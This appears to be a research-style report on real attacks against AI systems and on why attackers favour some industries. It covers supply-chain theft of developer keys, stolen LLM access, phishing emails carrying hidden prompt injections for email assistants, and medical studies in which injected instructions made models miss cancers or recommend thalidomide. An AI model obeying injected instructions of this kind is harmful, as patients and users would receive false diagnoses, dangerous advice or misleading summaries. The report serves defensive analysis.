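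The malicious versions were available for four hours, according to Strumpflohner, or just over five, according to Kurmi. Users of Nx raised the alarm. Because the stolen secrets were in public repositories, researchers could count the victims without anyone reporting a breach, which is rare. Wiz contacted more than 50 large affected organisations, and the vast majority said they had not known about the breach. Almost 90% of the leaked GitHub keys still worked more than a day after GitHub had removed the first repositories.

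AI was an unusual tool in this attack because it belonged to the victims. The attackers made programmers' own agents search for the programmers' passwords, which is also an attack on an AI system. The theft would have gone almost as well without the agents, and the later rounds depended on the stolen GitHub keys.

### LiteLLM, March and April 2026

LiteLLM is a free program that passes a company's requests to AI models from many suppliers. On March 24, 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of it to PyPI. Dholakia and Jaff, who run LiteLLM, believe the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner (*Security Townhall Updates*, 2026). LiteLLM's release system ran Trivy automatically without specifying a version, and in the same environment as the keys for publishing LiteLLM. Tampering with Trivy therefore gave the attackers access to those keys.

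The malware searched for cloud keys, database passwords and similar secrets, and sent them to the attackers. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), people who used its official Docker image, a ready-made installation, were not affected.

Accounts of the scale differ. LiteLLM says the two malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes, while PyPI gives over 119,000 in 2 hours and 32 minutes. Those figures work out to roughly 1,020 and 780 downloads a minute, so the sources disagree mainly about how long the malware was available. Neither figure is a count of victims, because automated systems often download the same package many times and one of the two versions did nothing unless somebody ran a particular part of LiteLLM.

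The malware was discovered because a bug made it keep launching copies of itself until the computer crashed. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how a plugin in the AI coding tool Cursor had automatically pulled in the new version of litellm, which contained the malware. An engineer investigated with the help of a coding agent, and FutureSearch alerted PyPI and the public. Hundreds of bots flooded the GitHub discussion of the attack with spam, presumably to slow the warning.

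The best-known victim is Mercor, which recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to produce training data for AI developers. Mercor told Fortune (2026) that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* also attributes that number to Mercor's own statement. The Next Web (2026) reports that about four terabytes of data were taken from Mercor, including identity documents, but relies partly on the hackers' claims. Meta paused its work with Mercor in response, according to SC Media.

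The malware in the March attack did not use or deceive an AI model, and the same code could have stolen keys from users of any popular package. Three days later, the attackers targeted Telnyx, a package for telephone services, in much the same way.

The second LiteLLM case, in April, was more clearly aimed at AI. A flaw let anyone who could connect to a company's LiteLLM server read its database without logging in. That database can hold the company's keys for several AI suppliers, which thieves can use or resell. Sophos says attackers exploited the flaw within 36 hours. The figure comes from *CVE-2026-42208* (Clark, 2026), a more cautious report by the security firm Sysdig.

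Clark counted the 36 hours from April 24, when GitHub's global database listed the flaw. LiteLLM had published its own warning on April 20, so an attacker watching LiteLLM's page had more than five days. Sysdig saw only attempts, apparently by one operator, and no sign that anyone used a stolen key. CISA would count an attempt as exploitation, so Sophos's wording is defensible, but it is not evidence that a theft succeeded.

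In these attempts, the attacker went straight to the three parts of the database with the most valuable secrets and seemed to know how LiteLLM names them. The AI system was therefore the target, and the attacker had prepared the method for it. We can infer little about the victim's industry from this, because a bank or a hospital can run LiteLLM too.

### Do attackers prefer software companies?

Attacks may be concentrated in the software industry because one theft can give the attacker access to many more victims. Someone who steals a programmer's publishing key can reach everyone who installs that programmer's package, whereas an attack on a shop's chatbot may expose only that shop's data. Some of the people who install the package have publishing keys of their own, which the attacker can then steal. PyPI describes this as a cycle that continues as long as it produces more keys.

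The LiteLLM attackers followed this pattern. Datadog Security Labs traces their campaign through Trivy, the JavaScript package repository npm and the security firm Checkmarx to LiteLLM and Telnyx. Akamai reports that a ransomware group later announced a partnership with the attackers, so the stolen keys may also have been valuable to criminals with no interest in software. The second round of the Nx attack is further evidence that stolen keys are valuable, since each GitHub key could open a whole collection of private code.

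Attackers would have good reason to steal from programmers even if no programmer used a coding agent. Datadog Security Labs' *Learnings From Recent Npm Supply Chain Compromises* (2025) counts more than 500 packages compromised in three attacks that year, including the one on Nx.

The other explanation is that software companies adopted agents early and publish more about attacks. About half of the Nx victims already had an AI command-line tool in August 2025, so malware aimed at programmers was likely to find one. It is hard to say how unusual that was. Wiz later found self-hosted agent technology in at least 57% of organisations (SiliconANGLE, 2026), but this figure isn't broken down by industry.

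Publicity clearly affects which victims become known. Much of the evidence in these cases was public from the start, including the altered code, the download records and the stolen Nx secrets. Suppliers also have to warn their users, whereas a company that merely installed the package can often stay quiet. Mercor mentioned thousands of victims, but it is one of the few to be named. Even if the others include insurers and hospitals, a list of known victims would make this look like a software industry problem. The Nx victims were not all software firms, as Safety reported several universities among them.

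Attackers probably target programmers because compromising one can give them access to other systems. So many of these attacks now involve AI partly because programmers adopted it early. The published cases can't show how much each factor contributes. The Amazon Q attack doesn't fit the access explanation well, since wiping a computer gives the attacker no way into another one.

Better data could show whether attackers target coding agents mainly for the access they give to other systems or because the software industry adopted agents early. If access is the main reason, attackers should target coding agents more often, per agent, than equally exposed agents in other industries, and the gap should persist as those industries adopt more agents. If early adoption is the main reason, software's share of attacks should fall as insurers and hospitals deploy more agents. Incident reports would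 also need to record what each agent could access. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend that they include an agent's tools, permissions and accessible data, which would let researchers compare agents with similar capabilities.

An experiment with decoys could avoid relying on which attacks get publicised. Researchers could set up agents that appear to belong to either a software company or an insurer, and give half of each group a fake key for publishing software and the other half a fake key to a single database. If attackers preferred the publishing keys regardless of the apparent owner, that would suggest they were seeking onward access. If they attacked all four kinds of agent equally often, software's prominence in the public record would more likely be due to adoption and publicity.

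## Attacks that reach every industry through a shared service

Software companies can also make up much of a list of victims simply because many of them use the same supplier. In August 2025, thieves stole access credentials from the maker of Drift, an AI chatbot, and used them to copy customer records from many companies. They could reach the records of any company that had connected them to the chatbot, whatever its industry.

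### The theft of Drift's tokens

Companies use Drift, a product of the US software company Salesloft, to talk to visitors on their websites and identify likely buyers. A connector copies what those visitors say into Salesforce, a service for keeping customer records (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

The connection depends on a token, a string of characters that lets one program use another on a customer's behalf. An administrator logs in to Salesforce once and authorises Drift. Salesforce then gives Drift a token, which Drift uses instead of a password. Anyone who steals the token gets the same access and doesn't have to pass a second login check, such as a code sent to a phone.

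Salesloft hired Mandiant, a Google-owned firm, to investigate. Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the supplier's security page, summarises the findings. Between March and June 2025, the attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account and downloaded code from it. They then got into Drift's systems on Amazon's cloud and took the tokens that customers had issued to Drift. From August 8 to 18, they used the tokens to copy customers' Salesforce records.

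Stealing from many companies took little more work than stealing from one. A Google analyst quoted in Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration* said that a single token stolen from Salesloft gave the thieves access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift. They also had a program that copied data automatically. According to Krebs on Security (2025), they took tokens for many other services, including Slack, Microsoft's cloud and OpenAI.

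The theft counts as an attack on a deployed AI system because Drift's permissions were part of that system. However, the attackers did not deceive the chatbot's model or need to send it a message. The same theft would have worked against the maker of an ordinary contact form with the same access to Salesforce, so it is not evidence that language models are easy to fool.

### What the thieves were looking for

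The most detailed account by a victim comes from Cloudflare (2025), which protects and speeds up other companies' websites. The thieves first entered its Salesforce records on August 12. Two days later they spent hours counting records and studying how its support team worked. On August 17 they copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the copying job to hide the theft.

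Support cases are valuable to attackers because customers sometimes paste passwords or keys into them. Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them all and saw no sign of misuse.

Larsen, Lin and colleagues, who investigated the thefts for Google, concluded that the thieves mainly wanted to collect credentials. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (2025) reports that they searched the stolen records for passwords, keys to Amazon's cloud and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Companies in every industry use these services, so the thieves could find useful credentials in any of them.

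### Who was affected and who said so

Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to The Hacker News (2025), but the attack failed or only partly succeeded against some of Drift's customers. Elastic, a software company, found that nobody had entered its Salesforce records, although a Drift connection had exposed one email account. The thieves also tried stolen tokens at the login company Okta, but failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved internet addresses (UpGuard, 2025).

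On August 20, Salesloft announced that it had detected "a security issue" and asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce. This first public notice did not mention that anyone had stolen tokens, as Krebs on Security points out. Cloudflare learned on August 23 that it was a victim and informed its customers on September 2. By that day, two large security firms, Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks, had also said they were affected, according to The Record. Elastic received no warning and discovered the exposed account through its own investigation.

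By early September, 22 companies had confirmed that the breach affected them (The Hacker News). A public list, *Companies affected by the widespread Salesloft Drift OAuth token compromise*, names 31, about 4% of Google's figure. How quickly they reported is hard to compare because the published dates refer to different events. UpGuard's table lists September 4 as the "date of breach" for the security firm CyberArk, more than two weeks after the copying stopped.

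### A list of victims that mirrors a list of customers

Nearly all of the 31 companies sell software, cloud services or security, which mostly reflects who bought Drift, a chatbot for sales and marketing teams. The thieves could enter only companies that had connected Drift, according to Security Boulevard's *Salesloft Drift Breach Rolls Up Cloudflare, Palo Alto, Zscaler and Others* (2025). They couldn't have used this attack on a bank without Drift, even if they had wanted to, so the list of victims doesn't show that they were targeting the technology industry.

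The named victims may be even more concentrated in technology than the 700 affected organisations. Clari/Salesloft lists Siemens and the manufacturer 3M as customers, so its products also sell outside the software industry, though neither company necessarily uses Drift. If a fifth of the affected organisations were outside technology, we would expect about six among 31 randomly chosen names. Security firms seem especially quick to disclose breaches. Sophos' *Advisory* (2025) told customers about the breach even though the company was confident that its core systems were unaffected.

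The thieves may have become more selective later. They copied records quickly, but using stolen keys to break into other systems takes time, so they probably had to decide where to start. Technology suppliers would have been a sensible choice because their support cases contain other companies' keys. Cloudflare expected the thieves to attack the customers of the companies they had stolen from.

The thieves seem more likely to have tried whatever keys they found than to have picked an industry, but the evidence is slight. On August 9, three days before entering Cloudflare's records, they tested a token that Cloudflare had issued to one of its customers. The token, which may have come from another Drift victim, was invalid. A record of the keys they went on to use would be much better evidence, but no such record is public. We can't draw on their past victims either, because Google found no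 compelling evidence linking the theft to a known group.

### Stealing and reselling access to AI models

Someone who steals access to an AI model usually wants the computing time. Running a large model is expensive, but a thief who uses someone else's account or server pays almost nothing and can resell access below the official price. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers, attributes the strong demand for unofficial access to high prices and to suppliers' refusal to serve some countries. Not every unofficial reseller sells stolen access, but those that do compete for the same customers.

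Thieves get some of their access from keys that owners have left in public. *Keys on Doormats* (2026) found 1,748 working keys to 14 popular online services on web pages. Thieves can also look for companies that have left their own model servers open to the internet. Many of these companies use Ollama, a free program that doesn't ask for a password by default. The search engine Shodan lists nearly 20,000 exposed Ollama servers.

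Researchers measure these thefts with honeypots, decoy systems that record what visitors do. Cohen and Fogel, of the AI security company Pillar Security, describe one such project in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (2026). Their decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, or 972 a day. Cohen and Fogel traced some of this activity to an organised business. Bots searched for open AI servers, and other machines tested them, usually two to eight hours later. A marketplace called silver.inc sold access to more than 30 AI suppliers at discounts of 40 to 60%.

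Cohen and Fogel call this systematic targeting, "rather than opportunistic scanning", and they are right that the attackers were deliberately looking for AI. But the attackers didn't choose targets by industry. They found servers through Shodan and similar search engines and took whatever was open.

Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes a simpler decoy from 2026, a cheap miniature computer set up to look like a powerful AI server. Shodan found it within three hours, and visitors began testing its abilities an hour later. It received more than 113,000 requests in the following month, but only 23% were aimed at AI. In the last week, visitors tried 175 times to use the supposed model for tasks. One wanted help with technical documentation for a microprocessor, and another wanted an erotic novel.

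Most of the traffic in the largest of the three measurements was reconnaissance. For *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) ran four decoy Ollama servers for 84 days and recorded 290,887 requests from 2,793 internet addresses. About 79% of the requests only asked for information such as the software version or the available models. Most of the questions put to the models were trivial, such as simple sums, and were probably tests of whether a real model would answer. Attackers also tried to install software for mining cryptocurrency and to read private files.

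These totals don't measure the number of thefts or thieves. Half the time, an address sent a given decoy only two or three requests, but one address sent 63,690 to a single decoy. Some visitors were probably legitimate researchers mapping the internet.

Thieves came to the decoys even though the servers belonged to no real business, which is good evidence that thieves don't need to know the owner's industry. Elzer and colleagues also placed two decoys with a commercial cloud company and two at a university. The cloud decoys received about three times as many requests, partly because of that one persistent address, but visitors behaved much the same at both. Nobody seems to have run the more direct test of labelling some decoys as hospitals and others as law firms.

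Someone who steals computing time has little reason to care which industry the victim is in, because the time is worth the same whoever pays for it. The victim's industry would have mattered just as little for the keys that attackers tried to take from LiteLLM servers in April 2026.

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, mention an extreme example in which a project turned the restaurant chain Chipotle's customer support chatbot into a free engine for programming tools. The project's users wanted help with code and had no interest in restaurants. The researchers found 513 public projects that repackage free access to AI products in this way, 93% of them created in 2026. Most of the products were general-purpose, such as the free web versions of ChatGPT and DeepSeek. This is milder than stealing keys, but 58 of the 62 services whose terms the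 researchers could check forbid at least one of the practices.

A thief who wants more than computing time might care which industry a server's owner is in. Some AI servers hold private conversations, and others use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to files, databases and other tools. By late January 2026, 60% of the traffic to Pillar Security's decoys came from what Cohen and Fogel believe was a separate group looking for MCP servers. Such a group might pursue a bank's server and ignore a florist's, but only after the same search had found both.

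### Phishing emails written for two readers

Email assistants give attackers another way to reach many industries at once, because companies of every kind use them to summarise messages. In October 2026, the security firm Barracuda reported a phishing email with one message for the recipient and another for their AI assistant (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*).

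The visible part of the email used the old trick of password-protecting an attachment, which makes it hard for security software to inspect, and giving the password in the message. Opening the attachment would have led to malware or a request for login details. The hidden part was an indirect prompt injection that could make the assistant describe the email as genuine or urgent. Someone who had ignored the email might then open it because of the assistant's summary.

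Barracuda did not report how many such emails it had found or how often assistants followed the instructions in them. The email came from a public-sector domain, so a database might list it under government. But an attacker could have chosen the domain just because its good reputation helped the email get past filters. Barracuda also described an invoice email with hidden text instructing the assistant to add an urgent task to change a supplier's payment details. That version targeted people who pay bills, who work in every industry.

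### What one shared breach does to a count by industry

An industry can appear in a count of victims even if no attacker chose it. In the invented list of 100 attacks used earlier to explain exposure, finance had 15 attacks and a tenth of all AI systems, which gave it a relative rate of 1.5. Suppose a breach like Drift's adds 700 victims to the list, and 35 of them are financial companies because 5% of the chatbot's customers are. Finance now has 50 attacks, but its share of the total has dropped from 15% to about 6%, and its relative rate from 1.5 to about 0.6. Finance looks much more attractive to attackers if judged by the number of attacks, and much less attractive if judged by its share or relative rate, although attackers' interest in it hasn't changed.

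Counting the breach once, under the supplier's industry, avoids this problem but leaves out the other companies that lost data. A better record would name the supplier and list the victims separately, so that researchers could compare the victims' industries with those of all the supplier's customers. If financial companies made up 5% of both groups, there would be no sign that the thieves preferred them. But if they made up 30% of the victims whose stolen keys someone later used, the thieves probably did prefer financial companies.

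## Medical AI: many demonstrations, few confirmed attacks

Researchers have been fooling medical AI models in the laboratory since at least 2018, but there is very little public evidence of anyone else doing so. Medicine would be near the top of the list if attackers chose industries by how much depends on their AI, because medical models can influence diagnoses, prescriptions and insurance payments.

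### A forecast from 2019

Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues argued in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (*Science*, 2019) that doctors, drug companies and insurers have reasons to deceive medical AI. Much of their argument concerns US medical billing. Doctors and hospitals send insurers standard codes that describe each visit and determine the payment, and insurers increasingly use machine learning to spot suspicious claims.

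Some providers "upcode", billing for a more expensive service than they performed. Others tell the truth selectively. The Endocrine Society, a professional body for hormone specialists, advised against using the code for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to refuse payment. It recommended listing the component diseases, such as high blood pressure, instead.

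Finlayson and colleagues expected these practices to become more sophisticated as insurers demanded more evidence. If an insurer paid for the removal of a mole only when a model classified a photograph of it as cancerous, a dishonest dermatologist might start by sending pictures of other patients' moles. If the insurer began checking whose mole it was, the dermatologist could alter the patient's own photograph in ways too faint to see, so that the model classified a harmless mole as cancerous. A drug company could do the same to the scans used to judge whether a clinical trial succeeded.

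The technique works, at least in the laboratory. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) built three image classifiers, for diabetic eye disease, collapsed lungs and melanoma. The classifiers were between 88% and 95% accurate on unaltered images. Faint changes to the images, computed with full access to the model, cut accuracy to zero. When the researchers instead computed the changes on a separately trained model of the same design, accuracy was close to zero for eye disease, 15% for collapsed lungs and 38% for melanoma.

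Some of the behaviour in the forecast is hard to call an attack. The *Science* article describes a hypothetical doctor who is certain a patient needs an opioid painkiller and adds phrases to the record to get past a model that would otherwise refuse it. Slee (2019), in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, replied that such tricks resemble the workarounds people use to fix a system's mistakes. If the model was wrong to refuse, the doctor has arguably corrected its mistake.

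In 2019, Finlayson and colleagues knew of no sophisticated attacks of this kind in healthcare, but thought the field was a "plausible ground zero" for them. More than seven years later, there is still no well-documented case of a doctor, drug company or insurer altering a medical image to fool a model. The billing part of the forecast is harder to check, because upcoding was already common and a fraudulent claim looks the same whether a person or a program chose the codes.

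### Hidden instructions in cancer images

More recent demonstrations use prompt injection. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) tested four general-purpose models that can read images and text. The researchers used 18 images of confirmed cancers, including liver scans, photographs of melanomas and microscope images of tissue. They asked each model to describe the image, and in 594 trials they added an instruction to report that the organ looked healthy. The instruction was either in the accompanying text or in the image itself, sometimes in tiny or low-contrast lettering that a doctor could easily overlook.

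| Model | Cancers missed without the instruction | Cancers missed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The researchers also tried telling the models to behave ethically and having a second copy of the model check the first copy's answer. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet clearly benefited. Telling it to behave ethically cut the success rate of attacks against it from 65% to 28%.

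These results are some way from clinical use. Even before any attack, the models missed between a sixth and two-fifths of the cancers, too many for a hospital to rely on them. All four are also old by late-2026 standards. The attack matters only where a hospital uses a model that reads text as well as images, because an image classifier of the kind Finlayson and colleagues built can't follow written instructions. The attacker would also need access to the image before the model processed it. Clusmann and colleagues suggest that this could happen at an outside imaging provider, on an unprotected disc or through a malicious browser extension.

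### Chatbots that advise patients

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models. In one of the 12 scenarios, the injected text promoted the opioid oxycodone for a patient with a cough. In another, it promoted thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for a pregnant patient with nausea. Some of the injected texts cited invented studies or guidelines.

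The models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of 108 conversations with an injection (94%) and in 4 of 108 without one. In 75 of the 108, the bad advice persisted when the patient asked a follow-up question. The researchers then tried the thalidomide scenario five times on each of three leading models of the time. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so four times.

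The test of the leading models assumed that malicious code in the patient's browser was changing messages on their way to the chatbot. An attacker with that much control could probably change the reply on the screen instead, without deceiving the model. The result is therefore better evidence of models trusting invented studies than of a new danger to patients. The experiments also involved no real patients, and no clinician reviewed the advice.

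Tests of real products are closer to clinical use. Researchers at the security firm Mindgard manipulated Doctronic, a medical AI that can manage prescriptions, into repeating conspiracy theories about COVID-19. Most of the effects ended with the session. But Doctronic also writes notes when it refers a patient to a human clinician, and the researchers found that these notes could include a false recommendation, such as a changed dose.

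HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI, investigated a documentation assistant after one of its researchers saw their own doctor using it. Within two hours, the team found a way to extract passwords, API keys and health data by combining hidden instructions with a flaw in software for making PDF files. This is the most worrying of the demonstrations because the product was already widely used and criminals are known to want such data.

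### Looking for a confirmed attack

Two web searches and one news search in late 2026 found a single claim of a confirmed malicious attack on clinical AI. They did not cover every entry in the incident databases, or the individual records of US device problems and health-data breaches. They would also have missed any attack the victim never noticed or did not disclose.

AI Security Wire's *Incident Report* (2026), an anonymous article, describes an intruder at an NHS trust in the east of England who altered between 340 and 400 chest X-rays over about six weeks so that a screening model would miss signs of disease. Radiologists had reviewed every case that the system flagged. The article doesn't name the trust or the supplier, and there seems to be no second source, although the trust supposedly notified three public bodies. It is also odd that the supplier reportedly noticed an unusual number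 of low-confidence scores, since the alterations were meant to make the model confidently report healthy lungs. Without corroboration, this shouldn't count as a confirmed attack.

Much of the other material describes demonstrations. OECD's *Medical AI Chatbots Vulnerable to Prompt Injection Attacks, Risking Harmful Advice* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, is about the simulated conversations that Lee and colleagues ran. The AI Incident Database holds a news report on the same study. Clearwater, a security company, lists the experiment with cancer images among its cases as an "Oncology AI System Compromise". Someone counting by title could record these entries as three attacks on medicine, although none of them involved an attacker.

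Other cases involve real patients but no attack. *Hospital blocks AI tool over patient data concerns* (ICT&health, 2026) is about a physician who had entered information from more than 100 patient records into an AI tool. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an AI meeting assistant that joined a discussion among hospital doctors in Ontario and emailed a summary, including details of seven patients, to 65 people.

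### What device reports can capture

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of problems with medical devices in a database called MAUDE. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. For *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) searched MAUDE and safety notices from 18 European countries for 903 AI devices. They found no reports or notices for 826 of them.

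Manufacturers had nevertheless recalled 22 of those 826 devices. The study included 43 recalled devices in total, so about half had no matching report or notice. A clean record is therefore weak evidence that a device has worked properly, and even weaker evidence that nobody has attacked it.

The existing reports contain little that would help anyone recognise an attack. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports on AI devices. None gave the location of the event, and about a third had no date. Fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports. Two reports were classified as deaths, but in both cases the family or the report indicated that the device was not to blame. The database also lacks figures on how often people use each device, so it has the same exposure problem as the incident databases.

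A manipulated scan might appear in MAUDE as a wrong result or a software fault. If a radiologist corrected the mistake, the manufacturer might never hear of it. MAUDE would not normally cover an AI scribe or general chatbot that isn't sold as a medical device. ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, now accepts reports of AI-related risks from healthcare providers, which could fill part of this gap (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*).

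The FDA also publishes warnings about security flaws in equipment such as insulin pumps and patient monitors. Its *Cybersecurity* page states that, in the cases it lists, the agency knows of no device in clinical use that anyone has deliberately targeted. The statement covers only those warnings, which are not specifically about AI. Breach registers can also miss attacks on medical AI, because health-privacy law sets deadlines for reporting exposed patient data, and an attack that causes a false diagnosis need not expose any.

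### Why so few cases are known

Criminals who want money from a hospital have easier ways to get it than attacking its AI. Healthcare in Europe reports that a phishing email let attackers into the Irish health service in 2021. Their ransomware, which encrypts data so that the victim can't use it, shut down computer systems across the country. *Cybersecurity Risk Analysis for Medical Devices in the Era of Evolving Technologies* (Chase, Christey Coley and colleagues, 2026) cites a ransomware attack on the cloud services of Elekta, a supplier of cancer-treatment technology, that affected treatment at more than 170 facilities. Ransomware requires no knowledge of medical models, so these attacks fit attackers' general preference for methods that take little effort.

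The dishonest doctor in Finlayson's forecast is unlikely to turn to ransomware, but also has an easier option than altering images. Upcoding requires no technical skill, and medical fraud as a whole amounts to $250 billion, according to the *Science* article. Altering images would gain the doctor little unless insurers based payment on a model's reading of them.

Limited access probably protects some systems. A stranger can't normally put an X-ray into a hospital's queue the way anyone can send a CV to an employer. Doctors already have this access because they supply the images, and other people are gaining ways to reach medical AI. Patients can type whatever they like into a medical chatbot. Karolinska Institutet (2026) discusses a hypothetical attack in which people book ordinary appointments and recite scripted symptoms, so that an AI scribe adds false histories to records that later train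 other models. Bettelheim cites a survey of 250 health security and AI officials in which 28% of organisations already used AI agents. If access has been the main obstacle, the first confirmed attacks should involve chatbots, scribes and agents rather than the software that reads scans.

Attackers can achieve less when people check a model's output. In a trial at five NHS trusts, described in Clinical Services Journal's *AI-driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis*, a model flagged abnormal chest X-rays so that radiologists could look at them sooner. The flags did not significantly shorten the time to diagnosis, so an attacker who removed them might have changed very little. *Jekyll* (2021), however, presents a way to generate false medical images meant to mislead both a doctor and a model. Nobody checks a chatbot's advice when a patient uses it alone, and in billing fraud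 the doctor who should catch the error may have caused it.

Hospitals may also fail to recognise manipulation, because models make mistakes anyway and a single missed tumour would look like an ordinary error. Finlayson and colleagues proposed storing a digital fingerprint of each image when the scanner takes it, so that investigators could tell whether anyone had changed it later.

Fraud or sabotage could go unrecognized for years, but that is a less convincing explanation for the lack of extortion cases, because an extortionist has to tell the victim about the attack. In AuntMinnieEurope's *When your AI reads the ransom note*, the radiologist Renato Cuocolo imagines a criminal who corrupts a small part of a hospital's data and demands payment for a list of what is still genuine. A few hospitals might pay and keep quiet, but if such extortion were common, some cases would probably have become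 public. The lack of known cases is therefore better evidence that criminals prefer ordinary ransomware than that doctors and companies are honest with medical AI.

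## Why attackers choose some industries and ignore others

An attacker who wants money has to earn more than the attack costs, and many attacks that work in a laboratory would lose money in practice. Criminals who hold a hospital's computers to ransom instead of altering its X-rays, for example, have probably chosen the easier way to make money. Similar choices explain much of the pattern of attacks in other industries.

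### What an attack has to earn

A simple formula gives an attack's expected profit, which is the average result if the attacker could repeat it many times:

expected profit = N × p × v − F

N is the number of systems the attacker can reach, p is the chance of success against each one, v is the gain from each success, and F is the cost of preparation. The table compares two invented attacks: a generic one, such as a hidden instruction meant for any AI assistant, and a tailored one, such as a set of documents written to deceive the claims software of a few insurers.

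| | Generic attack | Tailored attack |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable systems (N) | 10,000 | 50 |
| Chance of success (p) | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Gain per success (v) | $500 | $5,000 |
| Cost of preparation (F) | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| Expected profit | $3,000 | −$7,500 |

The tailored attack succeeds 50 times as often as the generic one and gains ten times as much when it does. It earns an average of $250 per reachable system, compared with 50 cents for the generic attack. It still loses money because the attacker can reach only 50 systems, too few to cover the $20,000 spent on preparation. It would break even at 80 systems and would need 92 to match the generic attack's profit. A tailored attack on a rich, badly protected industry can therefore be unprofitable if too few of its companies use the same kind of AI.

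The same is true of ordinary software. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) notes that attackers have mostly ignored programs with few users, even though these are less well protected, because the expected gain is too low. (It also argues that language models could change this.)

The gain per success is what the attacker can keep, which may be far less than the victim loses. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) describes a proof-of-concept attack on AI agents that trade shares. Posting a false news story costs almost nothing and can push each agent that reads it into about $16,000 of trades. But an attacker who traded ahead of the agents would make only about $10 from each. With 1,000 agents, the attacker would cause $16 million of trades and make $10,000. The attacker would also need capital and a brokerage account, and the account would give investigators a lead.

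### Finding victims worth the effort

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, worked out much of this reasoning for ordinary cybercrime. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2014), he argues that an attacker's average gain, counting failed attempts, must exceed all the costs, including those of finding suitable victims and turning access into money. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of a dog's name, which may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account. Finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

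Herley calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of people attacked adds little to the cost. Phishing is scalable, but attacks that require researching each victim are not. The formula above fits scalable attacks best because it treats all costs as preparation. Adding a cost of just 30 cents per system would eliminate the generic attack's profit, and adding $100 per system would raise the tailored attack's break-even point from 80 systems to 134.

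An attacker who puts effort into each victim therefore has to find unusually valuable ones. According to Herley's earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, this works only if the value is visible from outside and concentrated among a few victims. Wealth is concentrated enough, since fewer than 2% of people in the United States have more than the average, but an attacker also needs a way to recognise those people.

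Herley shows how hard it can be to identify the targets worth attacking. Suppose one target in 10,000 is worth attacking, and the attacker needs one attempt in 20 to pay off. The attacker must then find a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among worthwhile targets as among the rest, and few signs are that informative.

Attackers can use a company's industry to judge whether it is likely to be vulnerable, and the industry is easy to find out. As a made-up example, suppose that one company in 10,000 runs an AI agent that can be tricked into paying strangers, but one cryptocurrency service in 20 does. An attacker who needs at least one target in 20 to be vulnerable could target only cryptocurrency services. The same logic applies to fraudsters who want bank accounts, since anyone can see which companies are banks.

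Attackers are likely to choose victims by industry only when it is the best available clue to what they can gain. Thieves who resell access to AI models, for example, search for servers running particular software, which identifies suitable victims much more precisely than knowing whether a company is a retailer or a law firm.

The difficulty of turning access into money also helps explain why fraudsters attack banks' identity checks. A newly opened account contains nothing to steal, but it can help thieves move money stolen from other accounts. Herley points out that banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves with stolen passwords need "money mules", people who receive the money and quickly send it on by an irreversible method. Each mule is useful only once or twice before payments start to bounce, so recruiting mules is a bottleneck. An account in someone else's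 name can do part of a mule's job, and fraudsters used the ABN AMRO accounts in this kind of fraud. Password thieves and people who forge faces to pass identity checks may therefore depend on each other.

### Why attackers reuse old methods

The effort of preparing an attack also discourages attackers from developing new methods while the old ones still work. *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) presents a mathematical model of this behavior among attackers who target large numbers of machines. In the model, writing an exploit (code that takes advantage of a vulnerability) takes a lot of effort, while continuing to use it takes very little. The exploit gradually loses value as owners update their software.

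An attacker compares the cost of a new exploit with the revenue from the additional machines it would reach. A second exploit for the same version of a program would reach almost no additional machines, so it is not worth writing. An exploit for a different version may be worth writing, but only once enough owners have protected themselves against the old exploit.

Allodi and colleagues tested these predictions using data from the security company Symantec on more than a million machines, spanning up to three years. Repeated attacks on the same vulnerability were the most common pattern in all four types of software they examined. A machine's next attack became more likely to use a new vulnerability than the old one only after about 800 days. The results for server software were mixed, perhaps because its owners maintain it better and attackers have to adapt more often. The data dates from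 2013 or earlier and doesn't cover attacks on AI. The model also leaves out specialised groups that pursue a few valuable targets.

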